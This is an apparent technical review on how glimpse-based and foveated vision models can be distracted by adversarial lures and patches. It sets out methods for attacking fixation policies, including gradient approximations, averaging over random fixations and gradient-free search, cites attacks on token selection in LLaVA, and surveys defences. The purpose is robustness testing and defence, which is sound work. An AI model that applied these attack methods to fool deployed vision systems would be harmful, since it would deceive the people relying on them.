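In one of the original experiments, a distractor less salient than the target did not capture attention. In another study, Theeuwes found no capture with five items on the screen, a small effect with nine, and large effects with 12 and 20. Some researchers found that people could ignore a salient distractor in displays of four items. Theeuwes argues that the target is too inconspicuous in such a sparse display, so people examine items one by one instead of searching the whole display at once. This explanation supports his own theory, but it also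 suggests that search strategy affects whether a distractor captures attention.

These response times do not show where people looked. In 1998, Theeuwes and colleagues asked people to make a saccade to a uniquely coloured item while an irrelevant new object suddenly appeared. As *Dual Processes of Oculomotor Capture by Abrupt Onset* describes, people tended to move their eyes towards the new object instead of the target, an effect called oculomotor capture. According to *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, people notice some of these errors but not others.

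*Attentional Window Set by Expected Relevance of Environmental Signals* reports that an object that appeared suddenly captured people's gaze much more often when they expected such objects to be relevant. *Salient object changes influence overt attentional prioritization and object-based targeting* found that an object in a natural scene attracted more and earlier fixations if its salience changed while the viewer's eyes were still than if it changed during a saccade. This happened even when the object became less salient.

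Nothing appears suddenly in a still photograph, so these eye-movement experiments are more relevant to models that process video. The red circle is more like a lure in a photograph, since it stands out by colour and is present from the start.

People also look at many irrelevant objects in ordinary scenes. In *Predicting Visual Attention and Distraction During Visual Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Samiei and Clark (2022) used recordings of ten people searching for objects such as bottles and cars. They counted every fixated object other than the target as a distractor, then trained a network to find the targets and distractors in each image. The network's average F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, was 0.64 out of 1 for three types of target. People's distractions are therefore partly predictable, although this definition also counts useful fixations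 as distractions, such as looking at a table to find a bowl.

People can miss a target even without a lure. In 2017, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues reported that people often missed giant targets in scenes, while deep neural networks did not. The targets were easy to see but too large for their surroundings. Expectations about size probably help people dismiss unlikely objects quickly, but also lead them to miss real targets of an unexpected size. Human search is therefore not more reliable than the networks' in every respect.

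### How capture and recovery can both occur

A lure can capture a glimpse without causing an error if the model has enough glimpses left. Suppose a model takes $T$ glimpses and a lure holds $k$ of them. If each remaining glimpse has an independent probability $p$ of landing on the target, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-p)^{T-k}$$

With an invented value of $p = 0.6$ and four glimpses, the chance is 97% without a lure. It falls to 94% if the lure draws one glimpse, 60% if it draws three, and zero if it draws all four. For a model with only one glimpse, the chance would fall from 60% to zero if the lure drew that glimpse.

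In the search experiments, people usually left the distractor quickly, so they lost time but could still find the target. A model also needs a way to leave, such as avoiding places it has already visited, because several glimpses are not enough if they all go to the same distractor. Even if the model leaves, the distractor may already have produced a confident wrong answer that later glimpses fail to correct.

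The human experiments show that a visual system can be vulnerable to capture and still recover. People also have feedback connections, goals and expectations about the scene, so the experiments don't show that foveation or saccades alone produce the recovery. They also don't show how well a model would recover from a deliberate attack. They used the same simple red circle as the distractor on every trial, whereas an attacker with full access to a model can design a lure to hold its attention or place a new one wherever the next glimpse will land.

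## How should a glimpse model be tested against distractors?

A model may withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. Although one successful attack proves a weakness, a better attack might still succeed after many have failed. Glimpse models are especially easy to test badly, because an attack can be effective against recognition without being designed to move the model's fixations.

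Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common weak tests were in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences presented at one machine-learning conference as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the damaging perturbations. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

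### How a glimpse model hides its gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of obfuscated gradients, and a glimpse model can have all of them.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because one step isn't differentiable. In Saccader and FoveaTer, that step is the choice of the highest point on a map. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a similar choice in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss stayed roughly constant around an image, then jumped when a different set of values became the largest. The gradient reflected only the flat region around the current image, so even 400 steps of PGD seemed to find errors by chance.

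A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the model makes random choices, such as RAM-LPM's fixations.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in long chains of computation, such as a recurrent model with many glimpses. MGNet was trained with a scaled-down gradient to address this problem.

Several signs suggest that an attack has poor gradients. A one-step attack may beat a longer one, as happened with the Foveated Dynamic Transformer when it kept 29% of its tokens. A black-box attack may beat a white-box one, as happened with the BagNet in the Saccader test. Random guesses within the budget may find errors that PGD missed, a larger budget may not help, or an attack with no budget limit may still fail on some images.

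None of these signs shows whether an attack left out the glimpse policy. If the gradient through the classifier is good, longer attacks do more damage, larger budgets help and PGD beats the black-box attacks, so the test looks sound even though the attack wasn't optimized to move fixations.

### Averaging over random fixations

Attacks on randomized defences usually rely on expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a larger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

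This remedy needs a correction for glimpse models. Averaging the classifier's gradient is enough only if the image has no influence on the random draws. That is true of random padding but not of a glimpse policy, which uses the image to decide where to fixate. Ba and colleagues' sum over sequences of fixations $l$ gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, p(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\Big[\nabla_x\, p(y\mid l,x) + \big(p(y\mid l,x)-c\big)\,\nabla_x \log p(l\mid x)\Big]$$

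The first term is the recognition route. The second applies the REINFORCE rule to the pixels instead of the network's weights. When the attacker moves the pixels against this gradient, fixations that give the right label a below-average probability become more likely. The constant $c$, such as the average probability of the right label, reduces noise without changing the expected result. If the policy draws from a Gaussian distribution, the attacker can use the second term without needing a gradient through the crop.

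An attacker who averages only the first term over 1,000 draws gets a steady estimate of the wrong quantity, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes the same general point about a different kind of defence.

Random fixations also complicate scoring. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabelling an unaltered image on each run, so an attacker could resubmit the image until the classifier failed. With a 10% error rate, the chance of at least one error in ten runs is 65%, so counting one error as a successful attack would make the model look fragile even on clean images. Athalye and colleagues avoided this in several tests by requiring an error on all ten runs. Average accuracy over many new runs, on both clean and attacked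 images, is more informative.

### A differentiable stand-in for the hard choice

A policy that always fixates on the highest-scoring point has no probabilities to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues handle such cases with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but replaces the step that can't be differentiated with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

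Suppose the policy gives a score $s_i$ to each location $r_i$. The forward pass uses the location with the highest score, while the backward pass treats the fixation as a weighted average:

$$\tilde l = \sum_i w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

The attacker also replaces the crop with smooth interpolation so the gradient can reach $\tilde l$. A low value of $\tau$ stays close to the model's real choice, but the gradient almost vanishes when one location dominates. A high value gives a stronger gradient, but for a choice the model doesn't actually make, so a tester should try several values.

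Athalye and colleagues found that some of their attacks became much weaker or completely ineffective when they used the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. BPDA also often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, but it can be useful even when exact gradients exist. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it, and found that attacks using a stand-in sometimes beat those using the true gradient at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

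If two distant locations have high scores, the weighted average lies between them, where the model would never fixate. The attacker can instead raise the lure's score until it exceeds the current highest score, as CAA did with image tokens.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. A loss that rewards any movement of the fixations doesn't meet this condition, because fixations can move from one part of the target to another without causing an error.

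### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free attack compares the outputs of complete runs, so it includes the policy. Tramèr and colleagues broke k-Winners-Take-All by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from the 13.1% claimed by the defence's designers to 0% for the ordinary version, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the version trained on attacked images.

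When random fixations add noise to SPSA's comparisons, a tester with a copy of the model can reduce the noise by using the same random draws for both images in a pair. The tester can then score the finished attack with new draws. Without such a precaution against noise, a failed SPSA attack on a randomised model is weak evidence of robustness.

A lure allows an even simpler search. The tester can paste a picture of the attacker's class at each point of a grid and keep the position that does the most damage. If the picture does more damage there than an optimised patch of the same size, the optimisation has failed.

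### Fitting the attack to the model

By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues weakened or broke all 13 defences they examined. Researchers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, S3TA's developers say they used PGD for lack of a better alternative, though they doubted that it suits sequential models.

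*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised model with a version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness, PGD with increasing numbers of steps, the gradient-free Square Attack, and transfer attacks. The model's accuracy was lower under AutoAttack (76.6%) than under Square Attack (81.8%), as expected when gradients are useful. Even so, the paper doesn't treat 76.6% as the worst case.

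The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends adaptive attacks, a variety of methods and proof that the attacks have converged, but describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites this checklist. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no unified procedure for detecting hidden gradients across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

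A sensible minimum is to test a glimpse model with three attacks, one on recognition with the fixations held fixed, one on the fixations, and one on both. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best against it. If two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 correctly classified images, and no image is misclassified under both, robust accuracy on those images is 20%, even though accuracy under either attack alone is 60%.

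### Swapping fixations and pixels

A successful attack on both routes doesn't show which one caused the errors. A swap test can. The tester records the model's fixations on the clean image and on the attacked image, then forces the model to follow each sequence on each version of the image. These results are invented:

| Source of the fixations | Clean pixels | Attacked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 80% | 62% |
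| Attacked image | 55% | 38% |

The model lost 18 points with attacked pixels alone, 25 with attacked fixations alone, and 42 with both, which is almost the sum of the separate losses. If we average each effect over the two orders in which they can be added, the fixations account for 24.5 points and the pixels for 17.5, so distraction caused about 58% of the loss.

The interaction is the difference between the combined result and what simple addition predicts:

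$$I = 38 - 62 - 55 + 80 = +1$$

The earlier formula for accuracy explains its sign. In a one-glimpse model, let the attacked fixations change the chance of landing on the target from $f$ to $f'$, and let the attacked pixels change the accuracy after a hit from $a$ to $a'$ and after a miss from $b$ to $b'$. Then

$$I = (f'-f)\,\big[(a'-b')-(a-b)\big]$$

A distractor attack makes $f'-f$ negative, so the interaction $I$ is positive if the attacked pixels narrow the gap between hits and misses, for example by corrupting the target so badly that a glimpse that lands on it hardly helps. If the last cell were 50% instead of 38%, $I$ would be +13, and the damage from the two routes would largely overlap.

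A negative interaction suggests that each route depends on the other. Suppose a patch both attracts the glimpses and depicts the attacker's class. With fixations from the clean image, the model may never sample the patch. With clean pixels, the redirected glimpses land only on harmless background. The attack does most of its damage when the redirected glimpses and the patch are both present. If that lowered the last cell to 15%, $I$ would be −22.

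An interaction near zero can also hide two opposite effects. In the invented example, 15 of the 100 images might be ones that either route can break on its own, while another 14 might fail only when both routes are present. These two groups almost cancel in $I$, so the tester should record all four outcomes for every image.

Earlier experiments cover parts of this test. R-Blur's reported robustness corresponds to attacked pixels with clean fixations, and Zhang and colleagues made the equivalent swap for token selection, using random noise. In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) changed the fixations but not the pixels. They tested a 12-glimpse model, also called EVA, on CIFAR-10, along with the recurrent attention model.

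| Fixations | EVA | Recurrent attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Always at the centre | 57.6% | 45.1% |
| Random | 70.5% | 43.5% |
| Always in one corner | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Chosen by the model, in shuffled order | 71.3% | 61.3% |

Where an attack sends the fixations can matter more than whether it disrupts the policy. Scattering EVA's fixations at random lowers its score by only nine points, while holding them in a corner lowers it by 60. These tests involved no attacker, so they show how much bad fixations hurt performance but not how easily a lure could cause them. Pan and colleagues also propose replacing some of the model's fixations with human ones, but leave that experiment to future work.

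The shuffled results show why a swap test must preserve the order of the fixations. The test also needs a control, because forcing a model to follow another run's path may itself cause errors. For a model with random fixations, the tester can replay the path from a second clean run. If the replay lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%, only the loss below 77% is evidence of distraction. With soft attention, the tester can swap the attention weights and the values in the same way.

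### Measuring where the glimpses go

Two further measures describe the movement itself. If $B$ is the box around the target, $l_t$ and $l'_t$ are the fixations on the clean and attacked images, and $g$ is the width of a glimpse, then

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\,l_t\in B\,], \qquad M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert l'_t-l_t\rVert}{g}$$

The tester computes $S$, the share of glimpses centred on the target, for both the original and the attacked image. $M$ is the average distance the attack moves a fixation, in glimpse widths. If $S$ falls from 80% to 30%, the attack has drawn glimpses off the target. If $M$ is large but $S$ stays at 80%, the glimpses have probably moved around within the target.

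$S$ is informative only on images with small targets. Random fixations make $M$ positive even without an attack, so the tester should also compute it for two clean runs. $M$ also overstates the change when a model visits the same places one step later. Pan and colleagues compare EVA's paths with human ones using dynamic time warping, which can match points at different steps. They warn that two paths can look similar on such measures simply because both stay near the centre.

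Neither measure replaces the swap test, because a model may still recognise the target from its periphery after $S$ has fallen, or make an error for a different reason after its fixations have moved.

### What the earlier tests covered

The next table applies these questions to the main experiments. Budgets written as fractions limit how much each pixel can change, and a dash means the question doesn't apply.

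| Model or attack | Attacker's knowledge | Did the attack reach the policy or attention? | Budget | Trained on attacked images? | Handling of randomness | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops after the attack, 2015 | White-box, final crop unknown | No | Smallest found, and larger | No | – | Saliency maps compared |
| Retinal and cortical models, 2020 | White-box | No policy | About 1–13/255 | No | – | – |
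| R-Blur, 2023 | White-box | No, fixations frozen | 0.5–2/255 | No | Noise fixed, averaging tried | None |
| Saccader, 2019 | White-box and black-box | Black-box only | 2/255 | No | – | None |
| RAM-LPM, 2020 | White-box and black-box | Black-box only | 2/255 | No | No averaging reported | None |
| MGNet, 2021 | White-box | Perhaps weakly | 4/255 | No | – | None |
| FoveaTer, 2023 | White-box | No | Several | No | – | None |
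| Retina, 2024 | White-box and black-box | Black-box; unclear for PGD | 0.5–1.8/255 | No | 40 draws averaged | None |
| GFNet and FALcon, 2024 | Transfer | No | 8/255 | No | – | FALcon's starting points compared |
| S3TA, 2019 | White-box and black-box | Yes | 4/255 and 16/255 | Yes | – | One illustrated case |
| Foveated Dynamic Transformer, 2026 | White-box | No | 8/255 in the main comparison | No | – | None |
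| Attention-Fool on DETR, 2022 | White-box | Yes | Patch up to 64 pixels wide | No | – | Indirect, from an attention-only attack |
| Patches on Deformable DETR, 2023 | White-box | Yes | Under 0.4% of the image | No | – | Indirect, from redirect-only patches |
| DeSparsify, 2024 | White-box | Yes | 16/255 | No | – | Amount of computation |
| CAA on LLaVA, 2026 | White-box | Yes | 32/255 | No | – | Indirect, from dropping tokens |
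| FATA on LLaVA, 2026 | Vision encoder only | Yes | 2/255 | No | – | Indirect, from dropping tokens |

None of the models that choose a sequence of fixations was tested against a white-box attack clearly designed to move those fixations. Most attacks that did affect attention or selection targeted transformers.

The claim that GFNet and FALcon are inherently robust is weakened the most, because it rests on transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. GFNet's average accuracy was 49% when the perturbations came from a ResNet-34.

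Another result in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* weakens the explanation based on glimpses. On images attacked with PGD perturbations generated on the ResNet-34, a plain ResNet-50 scored 31% at full resolution and 46% when the researchers first shrank the images to 96 pixels. GFNet scored 58%, so shrinking accounted for more than half of its lead over the full-resolution ResNet-50. The paper also found that attacks reduced the number of starting points from which FALcon reached the right label, and in one image added a false detection far from the object. It calls for white-box attacks designed for these models.

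The table also weakens the robustness claims for RAM-LPM, FoveaTer and the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, whose accuracies under attack are best read as upper limits.

Luo and colleagues' claim that a new crop nearly restores accuracy is also weaker, because Athalye and colleagues averaged over the possible crops to defeat a later defence based on cropping and rescaling. R-Blur's result is more reliable, at least for the version with preset fixations.

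S3TA's lead over similarly trained networks was measured using an attack that could move its attention, although a better attack might change the size of that lead. The claim that attacks often work by distracting S3TA has much less support.

A stronger attack could only lower Saccader's accuracy further, so its failure doesn't depend on the attack being perfect. The same is true of the successful attacks on detection and token selection. A full swap test could still change the explanation for why those attacks succeeded, by showing how many errors came from the wrong selection and how many from altered content.

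## What makes a glimpse model harder to distract?

A glimpse model could move away from a lure after one glimpse, place some glimpses at locations a lure can't influence, compare runs from different starting points, or train on images that contain lures. Few researchers have tested these defences against an attack designed to move the fixations, so estimates of how well they would work against an informed attacker often rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

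### Forbidding a return to visited places

Inhibition of return makes a model less likely to revisit locations. *A Robotics-Inspired Scanpath Model Reveals the Importance of Uncertainty* (2024) traces the idea to Posner and colleagues, who in 1984 described how people temporarily reduce their processing of parts of a scene they recently attended to. Designers of gaze models later adopted it to stop their models from repeatedly choosing the most salient location.

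Barring a glimpse model from looking at the same place twice limits how many glimpses one distractor can draw. This needs almost no computation and can raise accuracy, as it did for the feature-based fixation rule that Hassler and colleagues tested. However, it also prevents the model from taking a second look at the target.

The model in *SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into a 4 by 4 grid and takes three glimpses, each centred on a different cell. The first cell is random, and the policy chooses the other two. To capture both choices, an attacker needs lures in two cells, but one small patch across the border between them could supply both. Blocking later glimpses within a circle around each fixation would prevent this, although a wide circle would also rule out a target next to the lure.

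The 2024 scanpath model explores a scene without explicit inhibition, guided by a map of its uncertainty about the objects there. An attacker might exploit this with a distractor that stays hard to identify.

### Several starts and a vote

A model can also run several times from different starting points, clearing its memory before each run, and report the most common label. FALcon uses many starting points but does not choose its label this way.

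Suppose a lure has a 30% chance of making any one run report the attacker's class, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least three of five runs report it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.16$$

Voting cuts the attacker's chance of success from 30% to 16% if the lure works on 30% of runs, but raises it from 60% to 68% if the lure works on 60% of runs.

The runs may not be independent. If they all begin with the same overview, a conspicuous lure can draw all of them, and the vote then fails as often as a single run. An informed attacker would optimise one lure to work on average across all starting points. The defender also has to run the model five times on every image, attacked or not.

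### Random fixations

A lure can't attract a glimpse whose location doesn't depend on the image. On SAFER-AiD's grid, three different random fixations would include at least one of the target's cells 61% of the time if the target filled four cells, but only 19% of the time if it filled one, whether or not there was a lure elsewhere.

Random fixations reduce accuracy when the target is small, as they did on Hassler and colleagues' images of digits among letters. One compromise is to choose only some fixations at random. SAFER-AiD's random first fixation has a 25% chance of landing on a four-cell target, and the policy chooses the other two fixations.

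An informed attacker would perturb the target, using a gradient averaged over the possible fixations, rather than try to move the random glimpses. A lure in another glimpse might also produce a wrong answer too confident for the random glimpse to correct.

### SAFER-AiD rebuilds the image

Each glimpse in SAFER-AiD keeps every pixel in the chosen cell, which is 56 pixels wide, and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. Over three glimpses, the model receives about a third of the image's pixels. A recurrent convolutional network fills in the rest, and an ordinary classifier labels the reconstructed image without retraining.

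Liu and colleagues trained the reconstruction network on clean images with random fixations, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MSE}_t + \lambda\,(1-\mathrm{SSIM}_t)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared pixel error after glimpse $t$, and $\mathrm{SSIM}_t$ measures how well local brightness, contrast and structure match the original. The weight $\lambda$ rises during training, so the network learns the coarse layout first and finer textures later. Liu and colleagues then froze this network and trained the glimpse policy by reinforcement learning. The reward is the classifier's confidence if its label is right, and the negative of that confidence if the label is wrong.

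Because the network has learned what clean images look like, it tends to replace a fine perturbation with plausible content. A distractor that resembles a real object already looks plausible, so the network would probably leave it in place. Liu and colleagues tested perturbations but not patches.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet after 25 steps of Auto-PGD.

| Model | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
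|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-Blur | 18.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| SAFER-AiD with ResNet-18, preset fixations | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| SAFER-AiD with ResNet-18, learned fixations | 28.6% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| SAFER-AiD with ResNet-50, preset fixations | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| SAFER-AiD with ResNet-50, learned fixations | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |

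In this test, the version with preset fixations has no saccade policy, and Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations for the version with learned fixations without passing gradients through its policy. They acknowledge that this is not a fair test of what the policy contributes. The learned fixations' lead of about three to five points may exist only because the attack was not optimized against the policy.

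The attack may also have been weak, judging by the ResNet-50 results. The undefended network kept 7.1% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, whereas the ResNet in R-Blur's own tests fell to 0% at about half that budget.

Liu and colleagues argue that a step without gradients inherently defends against gradient-based attacks. Elsayed and colleagues' test is evidence against this, since they broke Saccader, which has such a step. An attacker could also work around the step in SAFER-AiD, because its policy computes a differentiable probability for each cell. There are only 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 possible sequences of three fixations, so an attacker could weight every sequence by its probability instead of sampling a few.

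In the transfer tests, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on four vision transformers with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other classifiers. They used 2,000 images that all the classifiers had labelled correctly. TGR is an attack designed for transformers, and MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four source models.

| Attack | No defence | Random fixations | Learned fixations |
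|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 17% | 29% | 33% |
| MI-FGSM | 29% | 36% | 40% |

Random fixations alone account for at least two-thirds of the gain in robustness, so most of it comes from sampling and reconstruction. The learned policy adds about four points, but the attacker computed these perturbations on classifiers without such a policy, so the attack did not target it.

Under SPSA at 16/255, the defence raised average accuracy from 32.7% to 47.9%. This attack was evidently much weaker than the SPSA attack in the Saccader test, which cut a ResNet's accuracy to 0.1% with an eighth of the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues don't say whether SPSA queried the whole defended system or only the classifier.

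SAFER-AiD trains in only about 13 hours on one graphics card, and the same front end works with different classifiers. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed with ViT-Base but fell somewhat more with convolutional networks.

### Moving the camera

A model that controls a camera can look at an adversarial patch from an angle where the patch works less well. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built such a system, EAD, and tested it mainly on face recognition in a 3D simulation. The camera takes four views of a head wearing glasses with an adversarial patch that covers 8% of the image. After each view, the model updates its memory and chooses how to rotate the camera, within about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. These limits prevent it from turning the camera far enough to put the patch out of sight.

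The table shows how often the patch made the system misidentify a person as someone the attacker had chosen. The adaptive attack optimises the patch's average effect over all possible camera movements.

| Version | Patch made for one view | Patch made for several angles | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Ordinary recogniser, random views | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Model with memory, random views | 18% | 31% | 31% |
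| Model with memory, learned movement | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| The same, also trained on noise patches | 4% | 7% | 8% |

Random movement defeats a patch made for one view but not one made for several angles. Random cropping likewise works only against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. Combining the views in memory helps against patches made for several angles, and learned movement helps further.

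Wu and colleagues also attacked the movement policy, trying to hold the camera still where the patch worked. This attack succeeded on 9.4% of face pairs for impersonation and 16.8% for avoiding recognition, compared with 8.3% and 22.1% for the adaptive attack in the table. With about 100 pairs, the difference between the impersonation rates is a single pair.

In the formula for this attack, the attacker maximises a sum that includes the size of the camera's movement, which would reward movement instead of preventing it. This may be a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the experiment didn't test a frozen camera.

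Another attack followed the true gradients through all four views but succeeded less often than the adaptive attack, at 7.3% for impersonation and 15.8% for avoiding recognition. Wu and colleagues suspect that vanishing or exploding gradients weakened it. A better attack might therefore succeed more often than any of these.

One test of EAD comes closer to a distractor attack, because the patches were on roadside billboards and made a detector miss a vehicle elsewhere in the scene. Across 360 simulated scenes, the patches lowered the undefended detector's score from 46.6 mAP to between 31 and 34. EAD kept the score at about 39, recovering roughly half the loss.

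The successor to EAD addresses the problem of repeated views. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that EAD often returned to viewpoints it had already tried, because it chose each movement for its immediate benefit. Their system, REIN-EAD, learns to plan over as many as 16 views. If $L_t$ is the prediction loss after view $t$, the reward for each movement is

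$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

The policy gets more reward when a new view lowers the loss, and because the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, it also learns to favor moves that lead to reward later.

On face recognition, the most successful adaptive attack avoided recognition 14% of the time against REIN-EAD and 22% against EAD. On scanned 3D objects, the adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time, and the other attacks 2% to 4%. The adaptive attack always succeeded against the undefended model. In a driving simulator, patches on vehicles cut an undefended detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%, while REIN-EAD's stayed at 82% to 83%.

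Yang and colleagues could not extend the attack with true gradients from four views to 16. Longer paths may be harder to fool, or attacking them properly may just take too much computation. Longer paths are also slower. The reported time of 11.5 milliseconds seems to cover one view, so 16 views would take nearly 0.2 seconds, plus the time to move the camera.

An attacker could respond with a patch that works from every permitted angle, or with several patches around the scene. The defence also requires a scene that the camera can explore, so it can't help a model that takes glimpses of a stored photograph.

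### Training the policy on lures

A policy can learn to look away from lures if it is trained on them, though the evidence so far comes from patches that weren't designed as lures. Training EAD on patches of random noise cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 16% to 8% without lowering accuracy on clean images. REIN-EAD was trained on patches optimised beforehand to fool the image encoder. Against patches made for several angles, this lowered the attack's success rate from 12.8% to 7.4%, about the same as EAD's 7.2%.

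Preparing about 50,000 such examples took 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. Adversarial training like that used for S3TA takes far more computation because it generates new perturbations throughout training.

An attacker can respond with a patch unlike those used in training. Both systems trained on patches that covered a fixed share of the image, 10% in the case of faces. When the attacker's patch grew from 8% to 12% of the image, its success rate at avoiding recognition rose from about 14% to 34% against both. Part of this increase must come from the larger patch being more powerful, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. To train directly against distraction, a designer would need to optimise patches to redirect the policy and update them as the policy changed.

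### Guarantees from regions and masks fixed in advance

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified defences into derandomized smoothing and pixel masking. Certified defences guarantee an answer against any patch of a given size.

Derandomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi's method, counts votes from small overlapping regions, so its guarantee depends on how many of them a patch can touch. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch touches 8% of the regions if they are 32 pixels wide, so the winning class must lead by more than 16% of the votes. If the regions are 64 pixels wide, the patch touches 18% of them, and the lead must be more than 36%. Larger regions contain more of the target, which should make each vote more accurate, but they also let the patch corrupt more votes.

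Classifying a region at every position means running the classifier 50,176 times for one image. The 2023 paper describes this kind of defence as computationally intensive, and reports that Smoothed ViT, a version built on vision transformers, is more efficient and certifies more robustness without a large drop in ordinary accuracy.

PatchCleanser (2022) uses pixel masking, which hides part of the image and classifies what remains. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it lies. The model then labels the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence reports that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, adds every other mask to it in turn, and classifies the image again with each pair. It reports the minority label only if none of the second masks changes it, and otherwise reports the majority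 label.

The defence always reports the correct label if the model labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. Because $m^*$ covers the patch, the attacked and clean images are identical under it, so the model gives the correct label. A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because adding $m^*$ hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it survives under $m^*$, since every pair that includes $m^*$ also hides the patch. With 36 masks, checking the condition requires running the model on 36 copies of the image with one mask and 630 with two.

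This proof requires a set of masks that the attacker can't influence. If a policy placed the masks wherever the image looked most suspicious, an attacker could make another area look more suspicious and leave the patch uncovered. The vote-counting argument also fails, for the same reason, when a policy chooses the regions.

A glimpse model can still have this guarantee if the defence treats the whole model, including its policy, as the classifier. Under $m^*$, no part of the patch reaches the policy, so the fixations are the same as for the clean image under that mask. The glimpses can go anywhere within each masked copy, as long as the masks are fixed and any random draws are chosen in advance. In this example, the defence needs at least 36 runs per image, which could cancel out the computation that glimpses were meant to save.

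Small targets are harder to protect. If the target fits inside an area the size of the patch, at least one mask hides it completely, and the model has to predict the label from the surroundings. The guarantee must cover this case because the attacker could put the patch directly on the target. A distractor attack leaves the target visible, so a guarantee against distractors alone could be less demanding, but the defence would first have to locate the target.
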